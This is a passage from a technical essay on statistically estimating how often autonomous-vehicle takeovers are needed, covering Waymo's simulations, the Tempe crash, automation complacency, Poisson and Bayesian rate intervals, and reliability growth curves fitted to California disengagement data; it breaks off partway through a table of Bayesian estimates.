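The simulated head-on collision depends almost entirely on Waymo's assumption that the other driver would not have reacted. Late one night, a vehicle was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane, and the operator took over. In simulation, the software braked to a complete stop, and the other vehicle hit the car at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired, which is plausible for someone driving on the wrong side of the road. But if the driver had looked up and swerved, this override would count as unneeded.

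For simplicity, Waymo's models produced a single reaction to each situation, although real people vary a lot. Volvo allowed for some variation when it simulated the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe to see whether its own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off, would have prevented it. It ran 20 versions, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. This shows the uncertainty better than a yes or no, but 17 out of 20 is not a probability of 85% unless the 20 versions were equally likely. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

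Waymo's procedure also tends to undercount contacts. Engineers used the model of human reactions only when the first replay showed an overlap, so the model could turn a collision into a near miss but never the reverse. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some events without a simulated contact might have ended in a collision, for instance if another driver had been distracted, and that some simulated collisions might not have happened. They call the simulations "informative, but not definitive."

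A reader also has to trust Waymo, which built the models of human behavior, ran the simulations and graded the severity. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because the models are proprietary, and Waymo has an interest in concluding that its operators rarely prevented anything. To its credit, Waymo described each of the most serious simulated collisions individually. Two contacts happened both on the road and in simulation, and it counted the worse version of each. Having outsiders review a random sample of takeovers, with access to the sensor recordings, would do more to make these numbers credible than a better model would.

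### Spotting casual takeovers automatically

Simulating every takeover is a lot of work, and much of it goes into cases where the driver just wanted to drive. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to filter out these "casual" disengagements when choosing which takeovers a driving model should learn from.

The method looks for surprising behavior by other road users. A prediction model learns from the driving model's past experience how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians usually move, then generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead for each road user near the car. If the road user's actual position had a probability below 0.01%, the method classifies the movement as new to the driving model. It searches backward from the takeover for the moment when each road user first behaved this way. If none did, it labels the takeover casual.

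Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 frames from normal driving, in which no driver had intervened, and assumed that each was a casual takeover. The method correctly labeled 2,221 of them (92.5%) as casual, and ignoring road users more than 20 meters away raised this to 99.7%. The test measures how often the method raises a false alarm in ordinary traffic, but not how well it tells real casual takeovers from needed ones.

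Results for single frames may also look better than results for whole takeovers, because one surprising frame is enough to rule out the casual label. The method samples two frames a second, so a five-second recording contains ten. If errors were independent, a 7.5% error rate per frame would lead the method to mislabel about 54% of casual takeovers. With the lower error rate obtained by ignoring distant road users, it would mislabel only about 3%.

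The larger problem for estimating h is that an override the method labels "casual" may still have been needed. Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on frames in which the car had failed to detect garbage in the road. The method found no fault with the driving model in 94.7% of those frames. That was correct for their purpose, since retraining the driving model would not fix the car's perception, but a driver who steers around an undetected obstacle has made a needed override. The method would probably also miss a case in which the software picks a turn-only lane while everyone else behaves normally. It could help decide which takeovers to review first, but an analyst who discarded everything it labeled casual would underestimate the rate of need.

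### When the record omits the type of error

A driver can err by overriding when there is no need or by failing to override when there is one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies the same two errors in an automatic safety monitor, which repeatedly decides whether to allow the car's planned action or intervene. The paper treats each decision as a yes-or-no classification, where an unneeded intervention is a false positive and a missed one is a false negative.

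The distinction between unneeded and missed overrides matters for human drivers too. In the worked example, drivers make 44 unneeded overrides and miss 0.67 situations that needed one per 100,000 miles, for a total of about 45 errors. A company that recorded only the total could not distinguish these drivers from a group that never intervened without reason but missed 45 such situations over the same distance.

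An assessor who knows this might try to be careful by assuming the worst about everything else. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence in a system that the available evidence allows. They show that this caution can fail once the first error has occurred if the records don't include the type of error. Until then, the missing detail makes no difference.

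In one illustration, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the assessor knows only that an error occurred, roughly 10 billion more correct decisions restore 95% confidence that the monitor is good enough. If the assessor knows which of the two types of error it was, the same method requires about 10 trillion more, a thousand times as many. If the assessor has no evidence that a good monitor would sometimes make both types of error, no number of correct decisions is enough.

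A skeptic could have believed beforehand that a good monitor sometimes intervenes without reason but never misses a real danger. A single missed danger would then prove that this monitor is not a good one. If the record lists only an "error," the skeptic cannot draw that conclusion, because the error might have been an unneeded intervention. An assessor who lacks this detail therefore ends up with more confidence than the facts justify, which is why more information seems to leave the assessor worse off.

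For two errors of unknown type, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for two unneeded interventions, for two missed ones and for one of each, then use the lowest. This keeps the result conservative but requires much more evidence. A company could avoid needing the extra evidence by recording the type of each error.

Recording the type requires someone to judge correctly whether each intervention was needed. Salako and Muhammad assess decisions to intervene by reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention, and they cite the Waymo study as an example. Their calculations assume these judgments are right, so errors in the simulation add to the problem they describe.

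### The missed override in Tempe

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is an unusually well-documented missed override. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data and a camera that faced the operator:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
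| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software changes its classification repeatedly and discards her previous movements each time |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve onto a straight stretch of road |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes an imminent collision but suppresses its response for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk, and Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians there. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It also did not brake hard once it detected the emergency, because Uber relied on the operator to respond.

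This counts as a missed override only if an override would have worked. The NTSB calculated that the car could have stopped from 44 miles per hour in 2.1 seconds. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or soften the impact. The operator's last-moment steering switched off the automated driving, so a simple count of takeovers would include it.

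The danger can also keep growing after a driver starts to respond. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5% of 2,031 takeovers where a car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead, the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time left before a collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. Drivers have to override early enough to allow for this delay, which is one reason companies tell test drivers to act before they are sure they need to.

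About 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control within 3 seconds. Her quick response did not show whether she would notice a danger that the software had not flagged, so the share of requests that drivers answer promptly is a poor substitute for s.

### How attention falls as takeovers become rare

The operator had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. On her last trip, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the center console, where she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television show throughout. On the earlier loop of the route that night, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

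The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Uber's own checks support this broader explanation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it rarely looked at the camera recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. It had also stopped putting a second person in each car about five months before the crash.

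Experiments on visual search suggest the same. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Drivers watching traffic videos also miss rare hazards, and *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reports that this includes even the most dangerous ones. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that other researchers have found a similar effect in a driving simulator.

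Needed overrides are much rarer than the targets in these experiments. At 0.067 per 1,000 miles and 20 miles per hour, a driver would encounter one about every 750 hours, or about every 25 weeks at 30 hours of driving a week. Test drivers are trained and know what they are looking for, so the 40% does not apply directly to them. The research gives good reason to expect s to fall as software improves, but it does not provide a company with an estimate of how much.

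Drivers of ordinary cars also miss needed overrides. The NTSB (2026) reported on two crashes in which drivers using Ford's partial automation did not respond to stopped vehicles. One driver was distracted by the infotainment system and relied too heavily on the automation. The other was impaired, and other factors may have contributed. The NTSB also found that no federal rule requires cars with partial automation to record the necessary data, so other missed overrides may never be counted.

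Rarity affects unneeded overrides too. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that as threats in X-ray images of baggage become rarer, screeners find fewer of the real ones and raise fewer false alarms. If test drivers behave the same way, s and f fall together. They may also rise together. In one set of experiments on visual search, people found more of the rare targets only when they were shown bursts of frequent ones with feedback, and this also increased false alarms. A company that staged hazards to keep its drivers alert might therefore catch more real dangers and record more unneeded overrides, which would make its software look worse.

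Suppose the software in the worked example improves enough to halve h, from 0.067 to 0.033 per 1,000 miles. The drivers relax, so s drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and f drops from 0.44 to 0.2. The recorded rate is now 0.033 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.22 per 1,000 miles, less than half of what it was, but missed overrides have doubled, from 0.67 to 1.33 per 100,000 miles. The cars are now more dangerous to test even though the software is better, and a company that tracked only the recorded rate would see only an improvement.

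## Estimating a rate when there are many events

The calculations so far have treated the recorded rate as exact, but the number of events depends partly on luck. If the same cars drove the same miles again, they would meet different cyclists and delivery vans, and their drivers would take over a different number of times. Dozens or hundreds of events are enough to estimate how much luck affects the rate and to check whether the rate was changing.

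### A constant rate

The simplest model treats the events as a Poisson process, in which every mile carries the same chance of an event, regardless of what happened in other miles. The best estimate of the rate is then n ÷ T, the number of events divided by the exposure. The count varies by chance, and its variance (the average squared distance from the expected count) equals the expected count. If a fleet's expected count is 100, the standard deviation is therefore 10, and the fleet will usually record between 80 and 120 events.

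Analysts usually report a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time if the model is right. For a Poisson count, the exact version is the Garwood interval. Its lower limit is the expected count at which n or more events would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the one at which n or fewer would. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives the limits in terms of the chi-square distribution, which any statistics program can calculate:

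lower limit = ½ × the 2.5% point of chi-square with 2n degrees of freedom

upper limit = ½ × the 97.5% point of chi-square with 2n + 2 degrees of freedom.

For counts above 10, a hand formula in McGill University's *Approximate CI's for mean, µ, of a Poisson distribution* gives almost the same answer:

lower limit ≈ n × (1 − 1/(9n) − 1.96/(3√n))³

upper limit ≈ (n + 1) × (1 − 1/(9(n + 1)) + 1.96/(3√(n + 1)))³.

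The study by Hong and colleagues covers December 2017 to November 2019, so its figures describe the software of that time. Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements in 2,710,136 miles. The limits for the count are

224 × (1 − 0.0005 − 0.0437)³ ≈ 195.6

225 × (1 − 0.0005 + 0.0436)³ ≈ 255.3.

Dividing by the mileage gives an interval of 0.072 to 0.094 disengagements per 1,000 miles around the estimate of 0.083, or one every 10,600 to 13,900 miles.

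Zoox had 58 disengagements in 97,780 miles:

58 × (1 − 0.0019 − 0.0858)³ ≈ 44.0

59 × (1 − 0.0019 + 0.0851)³ ≈ 75.0.

Its estimated rate is 0.59 disengagements per 1,000 miles, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.77, or one disengagement every 1,300 to 2,200 miles. Waymo had almost four times as many events, so its interval is about half as wide relative to its rate.

### Events that come in clusters

Takeovers often come in clusters. If a construction crew moves the cones on a busy route, every test car that passes may have trouble until engineers fix the problem. A faulty software update can affect a whole fleet overnight. The ten or so driverless taxis that stopped together in North Beach were an extreme case.

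If a fleet has 50 overrides in 100,000 miles, the Poisson interval for its rate is 0.37 to 0.66 per 1,000 miles. But if the overrides happened at 10 construction sites, five at each, chance determined how many sites the cars came across. The exact interval for a count of 10 sites is 4.8 to 18.4, which at five overrides per site gives 24 to 92 overrides, or 0.24 to 0.92 per 1,000 miles. This interval is more than twice as wide for the same count and mileage.

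The old disengagement reports rarely showed which events belonged together. (The times and coordinates in the new system failure reports may make this easier.) Analysts have therefore measured clustering indirectly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, used monthly totals for the same four companies, taken from cleaned files that Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) released with *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*. They fitted a model to each company and compared the number of events in each month with the number the model predicted:

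dispersion = the sum over all months of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected, divided by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters.

If the model predicts 9 events in a month and 15 happen, that month adds (15 − 9)² ÷ 9 = 4 to the sum. Without clustering, the dispersion should be close to 1, and with 24 months of data it would usually fall between about 0.4 and 1.6.

A simple correction is to stretch the interval by the square root of the dispersion. The table applies it to all four companies, with rates per 1,000 miles:

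| Company | Rate | Poisson interval | Dispersion | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | 0.072–0.094 | 2.03 | 0.068–0.099 |
| Cruise | 0.120 | 0.102–0.141 | 1.09 | 0.101–0.142 |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | 0.163–0.303 | 2.99 | 0.118–0.360 |
| Zoox | 0.593 | 0.450–0.767 | 1.12 | 0.442–0.777 |

None of the Poisson intervals overlap, so luck alone would not explain the ranking. After the correction widens the intervals, Pony AI's overlaps with Cruise's. The widened intervals are approximate because Pan and colleagues measured the scatter around a trend rather than around a constant rate. Pony AI's dispersion estimate is also less reliable than the others because the company drove very little at first. In a month with only 0.1 expected events, a single event adds 8.1 to the sum used to calculate dispersion.

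The square-root correction widens the interval without describing how the clusters arise. A negative binomial model goes further by letting the underlying rate vary at random around an average, from month to month or from car to car. The variance of a count is then

expected count + a × (expected count)²,

where a measures how much the underlying rate varies. Insurers have the same problem with claims, and *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* (2023) uses the negative binomial because claim counts often vary more than a Poisson model allows.

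Pan and colleagues mention this model as an alternative but do not fit it. For Waymo, a rough calculation is possible. Its cars averaged 9.3 disengagements a month, and a dispersion of 2.03 implies a variance of about 18.9, so a is about 0.11. If the mileage were the same every month, the underlying rate would typically be about a third (√0.11) above or below its average. Driving more miles in a single month would not remove this variation, so that month's rate could still be a third away from the long-run average. Spreading test miles over many months therefore gives a more reliable estimate of the long-run rate.

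### A rate that changes over time

A changing rate can be a bigger problem than clustering, because the average may not describe the fleet at any stage. If the rate is assumed constant, the interval for Cruise is 0.102 to 0.141 per 1,000 miles. In the curve that Hong and colleagues fitted, Cruise's rate was about 0.2 at the start of the period and 0.05 at the end, both outside that interval.

Their model splits each car's expected number of events per day, its intensity, into two parts:

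intensity of car i on day t = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t).

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is a baseline rate per 1,000 miles that all of a company's cars share. If the baseline is 0.1 and a car drives 50 miles, the expected number of events that day is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The model assumes that doubling the miles doubles the expected events. Companies reported each car's mileage by month, so Hong and colleagues spread each month's miles evenly over its days. Their data start in December 2017 because companies had not reported the exact dates of disengagements before then.

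To fit the baseline, they looked for the curve that made the recorded events most probable. The logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is

the sum of log(intensity) over all events − the expected number of events over all driving.

Raising the curve on days with events increases the first part, but raising it where cars drive a long way without an event increases the second part, which lowers the total. With a constant rate λ, the formula reduces to n log λ − λT plus a fixed number, which is largest at λ = n ÷ T, the simple estimate from before.

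Suppose a fleet has 8 disengagements in 10,000 miles in its first year and 8 in 40,000 miles in its second. A constant rate of 0.32 per 1,000 miles gives a log-likelihood of −34.2, leaving out the fixed number. Separate rates of 0.8 and 0.2 give −30.7, which is better, but a model with more parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty:

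AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × number of parameters.

The model with a constant rate scores 70.5, and the model with two rates scores 65.3. Lower scores are better, so the evidence favors a change in the rate, even though the fleet had the same number of disengagements each year.

Hong and colleagues tried three curves from software reliability, where engineers fix bugs as testers find them. Each formula gives the expected number of events by day t for a car that drives 1,000 miles a day, and the θs are constants to estimate:

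| Curve | Expected events by day t | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | log(1 + θ₁θ₂t) ÷ θ₁ | The rate falls from the start, but the total never stops growing |
| Gompertz | θ₁ × θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₁θ₃ | The rate can rise before it falls, and the total levels off |
| Weibull | θ₁ × (1 − exp(−θ₂ × t^θ₃)) | The rate falls from the start or rises first, depending on θ₃, and the total levels off |

A total that levels off makes more sense for a program with a fixed number of bugs than for a car, which keeps encountering new situations.

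None of these curves can follow a rate that rises and falls several times. Hong and colleagues built a more flexible cumulative curve from I-splines, which are smooth curves that start at zero and never decrease. They added several together with no negative weights, so the total could never fall, and used the AIC to choose how many to include. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 cars, the Gompertz curve was more accurate than the spline when the true curve had a Gompertz shape, but otherwise adding cars hardly reduced the Gompertz curve's error.

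To measure the uncertainty of the spline, they used a bootstrap, which refits the model to many altered versions of the data:

1. Give each car a random weight that averages 1.
2. Refit the curve, counting each car's events and miles according to its weight.
3. Repeat this many times (5,000 in the simulations) and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the curves.

Random weights keep every car in the estimate, whereas an ordinary bootstrap draws cars at random and can leave some out. Pony AI had 23 cars, and an ordinary bootstrap would omit both cars in any given pair about 12% of the time.

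Hong and colleagues widened these ranges further to get a band that should contain the whole curve. In the simulations, the bands still contained the true curve less than 95% of the time for small fleets, and came close to 95% only for fleets of more than 200 cars. Only Cruise, with 304 cars, had a fleet that large. The bootstrap also gives each car an independent weight, so it can account for events that cluster on one car but not for a bad week that affects the whole fleet.

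### Whether some cars were worse than others

The model assumes that all of a company's cars share one baseline. To test this, Hong and colleagues multiplied each car's intensity by a random factor, its "frailty," which averages 1 across the fleet. If the variance of this factor is zero, the cars do share one baseline. This is the same idea as the negative binomial, except that the rate varies between cars instead of between months.

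The estimated variance was 0.0001 or less for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI. For Zoox it was 0.0197, so a typical car's rate was about 14% above or below the average. None of the four estimates was distinguishable from zero. The p-values in Hong and colleagues' 2022 journal version ranged from 0.72 to 0.997, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of a difference.

The test would have missed many real differences between cars, because Waymo's cars averaged 1.8 disengagements each and Cruise's only 0.5. A car with no disengagements could be excellent or just average. The result does not conflict with the clustering in Waymo's monthly totals, since identical cars can all disengage more often in the same month.

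### Which curve fitted which company

The table shows how many AIC points each model scored above the best one for that company, so 0 marks the best model:

| Company | Musa-Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13.57 | 13.49 | 14.39 | 0 |
| Cruise | 5.18 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 0 |
| Pony AI | 20.06 | 24.83 | 19.00 | 0 |
| Zoox | 0 | 1.86 | 1.69 | 1.09 |

Among the three simple curves, Gompertz was best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI and Musa-Okumoto for Zoox. But for Waymo, Gompertz and Musa-Okumoto were effectively tied, only 0.08 points apart, and the spline beat both by more than 13 points. The journal version also fitted a separate constant rate to each month, and these rates rose and fell in the same pattern as the spline, which shows that Waymo's recorded rate did fluctuate.

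Hong and colleagues describe Waymo's rate as starting near 0.1 per 1,000 miles and decreasing to about 0.05. But the Gompertz curve with their published parameters starts at about 0.076, rises to 0.094 after eight months, and then falls to 0.056. For Cruise, the curve falls almost throughout, from 0.23 to 0.05.

For Zoox, the best-fitting Musa-Okumoto curve was a flat line at 0.593 per 1,000 miles, with an interval of 0.459 to 0.767 that nearly matches the exact interval. A constant rate needs one parameter instead of two, so its AIC would be 2 points lower, better than any of the four models in Zoox's row.

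Pan and colleagues fitted a simpler trend, in which the rate changes by the same percentage every month, and allowed for clustering. Compounding their monthly figures from December 2017 to November 2019 gives:

| Company | Change per month | Change over the period | 95% interval for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | −38% | −70% to +27% |
| Cruise | −7.0% | −81% | −89% to −67% |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | −97% | −99.5% to −77% |
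| Zoox | +0.8% | +20% | −57% to +239% |

The decline in Waymo's rate is no longer distinguishable from zero, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress. But a steady percentage change poorly describes a rate that rose and then fell, so their result does not rule out a real decline in the second year.

Zoox's 58 events are too few to establish that its rate was constant, because the interval includes both a rate that fell by more than half and one that more than tripled.

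### Two Pony AI cars

Pony AI appears to have improved the most. Its fitted rate fell from about 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.1, which Hong and colleagues cite as evidence of "a lot of improvement." But all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about 10 miles a day.

If both cars drove 10 miles every day, they covered 4,000 miles in that time. The fitted Weibull curve would then give about 12 disengagements, or 3 per 1,000 miles. That would leave 31 disengagements in the other 187,000 miles, or 0.17 per 1,000. About 2% of the miles would account for more than a quarter of the disengagements.

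The two cars may have been running early software that Pony AI then improved, or testing difficult maneuvers that the rest of the fleet did not attempt. The data are not enough to tell which. The problem is visible in the bootstrap, where the band is very wide because the early part of the curve changes a great deal with the weights of the two cars. None of the three simple curves followed the recorded counts closely either. As a base rate, 0.17 per 1,000 miles summarizes most of Pony AI's driving better than the overall 0.225 or the starting rate of 10.

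### What a falling curve shows

The evidence of a falling rate is strongest for Cruise, which had 304 cars, little sign of clustering, and a large decline in both analyses. But a recorded rate can also fall without any improvement in the software, if drivers miss more of the situations that need an override or make fewer unnecessary overrides.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that human drivers started 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 California reports, in some cases out of caution. If Cruise's share was similar in 2017, eliminating every disengagement started by the software would have lowered its rate by only 14%. In that case, drivers must have taken over much less often for the rate to fall by about 80%. They may have had fewer reasons to, or become more willing to wait.

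The files do not include driving speed, road type or vehicle model, so researchers cannot check whether Cruise's cars moved to easier conditions. Cruise could have resolved much of this uncertainty by having the same drivers test old and new software on the same routes, without telling them which version was running.

### Waymo after 2019

A curve that fits past disengagements can forecast future ones badly. Caleb King, one of Hong's co-authors, extended Waymo's disengagement data to cover 2014 to 2021 in a talk published in 2024 by the statistical software company JMP. The number of disengagements fell to six or seven a month, then jumped to almost 30 in 2021, when Waymo brought in a new series of vehicles.

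Extending the Gompertz curve to the end of November 2021 predicts about one disengagement per 90,000 miles. To have 30 a month at that rate, Waymo's test cars would have needed to drive 2.7 million miles a month, as much as in the two years of the original study. Hong and colleagues did not make this forecast, but anyone using the curve to predict overrides would have been far off.

King also estimated rates for individual cars. Cars in the older series went about five months between disengagements, at a roughly constant rate. The newer cars started at about two months and soon fell below one. These estimates probably understate the gap for a typical car, because they exclude cars with fewer than three disengagements, which King's software could not fit a model to. The gaps are also measured in months, so a car that drove more would look worse.

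King defended ignoring mileage by plotting Waymo's monthly miles against its disengagements, which showed little relationship. But the plot combined years with different rates per mile. In the example with 8 disengagements each year, mileage quadrupled while the count stayed the same, so a similar plot would wrongly suggest that distance did not matter.

JMP's *Exploring Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a later talk from the same research group, fitted growth curves to Waymo's collisions. It found that collisions accumulated more slowly after a turning point in August 2022. This model also used calendar dates rather than miles. Waymo's testing had stopped for part of 2020 and peaked in 2021 and 2022, so the steep rise before the turning point may largely reflect more driving.

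The talk did use per-mile rates when it compared disengagements with collisions. Months with higher disengagement rates tended to have higher collision rates, and the relationship was statistically significant but modest. This is some evidence that the disengagement rate is informative about safety, although a month of difficult driving could raise both rates.

### Planning a test around the rate

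The group has also used these models to decide how much testing a company needs. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) choose the number of cars, the length of the test and the most disengagements a fleet can have and still pass. They balance the risk of passing a fleet that is not reliable enough against the risk of failing one that is.

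Suppose 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles is unacceptable and 0.05 is good. A fleet passes a 100,000-mile test if it has at most 5 disengagements. A fleet at the unacceptable rate then passes 7% of the time, and a fleet at the good rate fails 38% of the time. Doubling the test to 200,000 miles and raising the limit to 13 keeps the chance of passing an unacceptable fleet at 7% and cuts the chance of failing a good one to 14%.

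If the rate is constant, it makes no difference whether 10 cars drive those miles in a year or 120 cars drive them in a month. If the rate is falling, the longer test gives engineers more time to improve the software, so the plan needs an assumption about how fast the rate will fall. Zheng, Lu and colleagues base their assumption mainly on Waymo's record from 2017 to 2019. A plan based on that decline continuing would have been too lenient for the vehicles Waymo introduced in 2021.

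## Estimating a rate when there are few events or none

The Poisson intervals and Hong and colleagues' curves work best with dozens of events, but a company may have none. Its cars may drive for a month without needing an override, or its drone may complete a week of test flights without the pilot stepping in. The estimated rate is then zero, which is implausibly low, but the exposure still limits how high the true rate could reasonably be.

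### What a record of zero rules out

If events happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none over an exposure T is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which an empty record would turn up only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T = 2.996 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T.

With no events, the two-sided 95% Garwood interval would have an upper limit of 3.7 ÷ T. The lower limit is zero anyway, so analysts usually put the whole 5% chance of error on the upper limit.

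Suppose a company flies a new delivery drone for 150 hours and the pilot never overrides it. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 150 = 0.02 overrides per hour, or one every 50 hours. If the company then flew 1,000 of these drones for five hours a day each, it could face 100 overrides a day, and that rate would still be consistent with the test. Similarly, the X-62A's safety pilots never had to switch off the software during its dogfights. If those dogfights had lasted ten hours in total, the upper limit would be one switch-off every 3.3 hours.

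Regulators rely on flight tests of this kind. The FAA (2022) included durability and reliability testing in its airworthiness criteria for Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone. The bound holds only if the aircraft stays the same throughout the test. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) assumes this, since it covers only manufacturers that have finished their design work and are flying a "stable and controlled system."

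If a test fleet drives 100,000 miles without needing an override, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 0.03 needed overrides per 1,000 miles, or about one every 33,000 miles. An empty takeover log is not enough to show that no override was needed, because it leaves out cases where the driver should have taken over but didn't.

The method changes little when there are a few events. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one event, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. With one needed override in 100,000 miles, the fleet's limit would be 0.047 per 1,000 miles.

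A test that allows no events is short, but good systems often fail it. A fleet whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing. In the test plans that Zheng and colleagues based on Waymo's record, a test that allowed no disengagements had about a 25% chance of being passed, and a fleet that failed still had about a 31% chance of being good enough. Allowing 50 disengagements raised the chance of passing to above 90% and cut the chance that a failed fleet was good enough to below 2%, but that test took 2,833 vehicle-days.

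### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. The calculation treats each mile as a separate trial. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, then n miles without a death give a confidence of

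C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R).

With C at 95% and R at 0.9999999891, n is 275 million miles. The simpler formula gives the same result when 2.996 is divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That mileage is a minimum because it assumes the fleet never kills anyone. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. The relative standard error of a count is about 1 divided by its square root, so the fleet would need (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

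Fleets have grown since then. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in February 2026, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, though 8.8 billion would still take 42 years. A company would probably update its software many times in 16 months, so no single version would have driven all 275 million miles.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, arguing that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal. He estimated from the RAND graph that about 1 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers. The formula gives 1.6 million miles at the police-recorded rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles, and 0.8 million at 382, one estimate of the true rate. But a fleet is unlikely to drive that far without a crash.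 Google's cars had 11 in their first 1.3 million autonomous miles, most of them too minor to report. Crash counts can also substitute for death counts only if software and people crash in similar ways, and a car that has few minor crashes could still fail to detect a pedestrian at night.

Needed overrides lie between these extremes. The table shows both calculations for Waymo's disengagements in California, for the contacts that, according to its simulations, its operators prevented around Phoenix, and for deaths caused by human drivers.

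| Event | One every | Event-free miles to show it is no more frequent | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement, 2017–2019 | 12,099 miles | 36,000 | 1.2 million |
| Override that prevented a contact | 226,000 miles | 680,000 | 22 million |
| Override that prevented an airbag deployment | 1.22 million miles | 3.7 million | 117 million |
| Death, human drivers | 92 million miles | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

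Most dangerous situations do not end in a death, so overrides that prevent a serious crash are much more common than fatal crashes. They are rarer than ordinary disengagements because most takeovers do not prevent a crash. A large test fleet can drive enough miles to estimate how often these overrides occur, provided someone reviews its takeovers to identify them.

### Starting from a prior

When events are few, knowledge from outside the test can help. Bayesian estimation begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. For event rates, analysts often choose a gamma distribution because the arithmetic is easy. Its density is proportional to

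λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ),

where a and b set its shape. The probability of n events over an exposure T is proportional to λⁿ × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + T in place of b. Its average is

estimated rate = (a + n) ÷ (b + T).

The prior therefore works like a earlier events over b earlier miles.

Suppose a newcomer has 3 disengagements in 20,000 miles and wants to make use of the four companies whose records Hong and colleagues analyzed. Those companies' rates average 0.255 per 1,000 miles, with a standard deviation of 0.233. A gamma distribution has that average and spread if a = 0.255² ÷ 0.233² ≈ 1.2 and b = 0.255 ÷ 0.233² ≈ 4.7 thousand miles. The update gives

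(1.2 + 3) ÷ (4.7 + 20) = 0.17 per 1,000 miles,

with a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.37. The newcomer's own data alone would give 0.15, with a Garwood interval of 0.03 to 0.44. The prior pulls the estimate up a little and narrows the range.

A different prior can change the answer completely. The newcomer might consider its cars equivalent to Waymo's and count all of Waymo's record as its own (a = 224, b = 2,710), or do the same with Zoox's (a = 58, b = 97.8). The table shows the estimated rate per 1,000 miles for three possible test results:

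| Prior | 0 events in 20,000 miles | 3 events in 20,000 miles | 300 events in 2 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the four companies | 0.049 | 0.170 | 0.150 |
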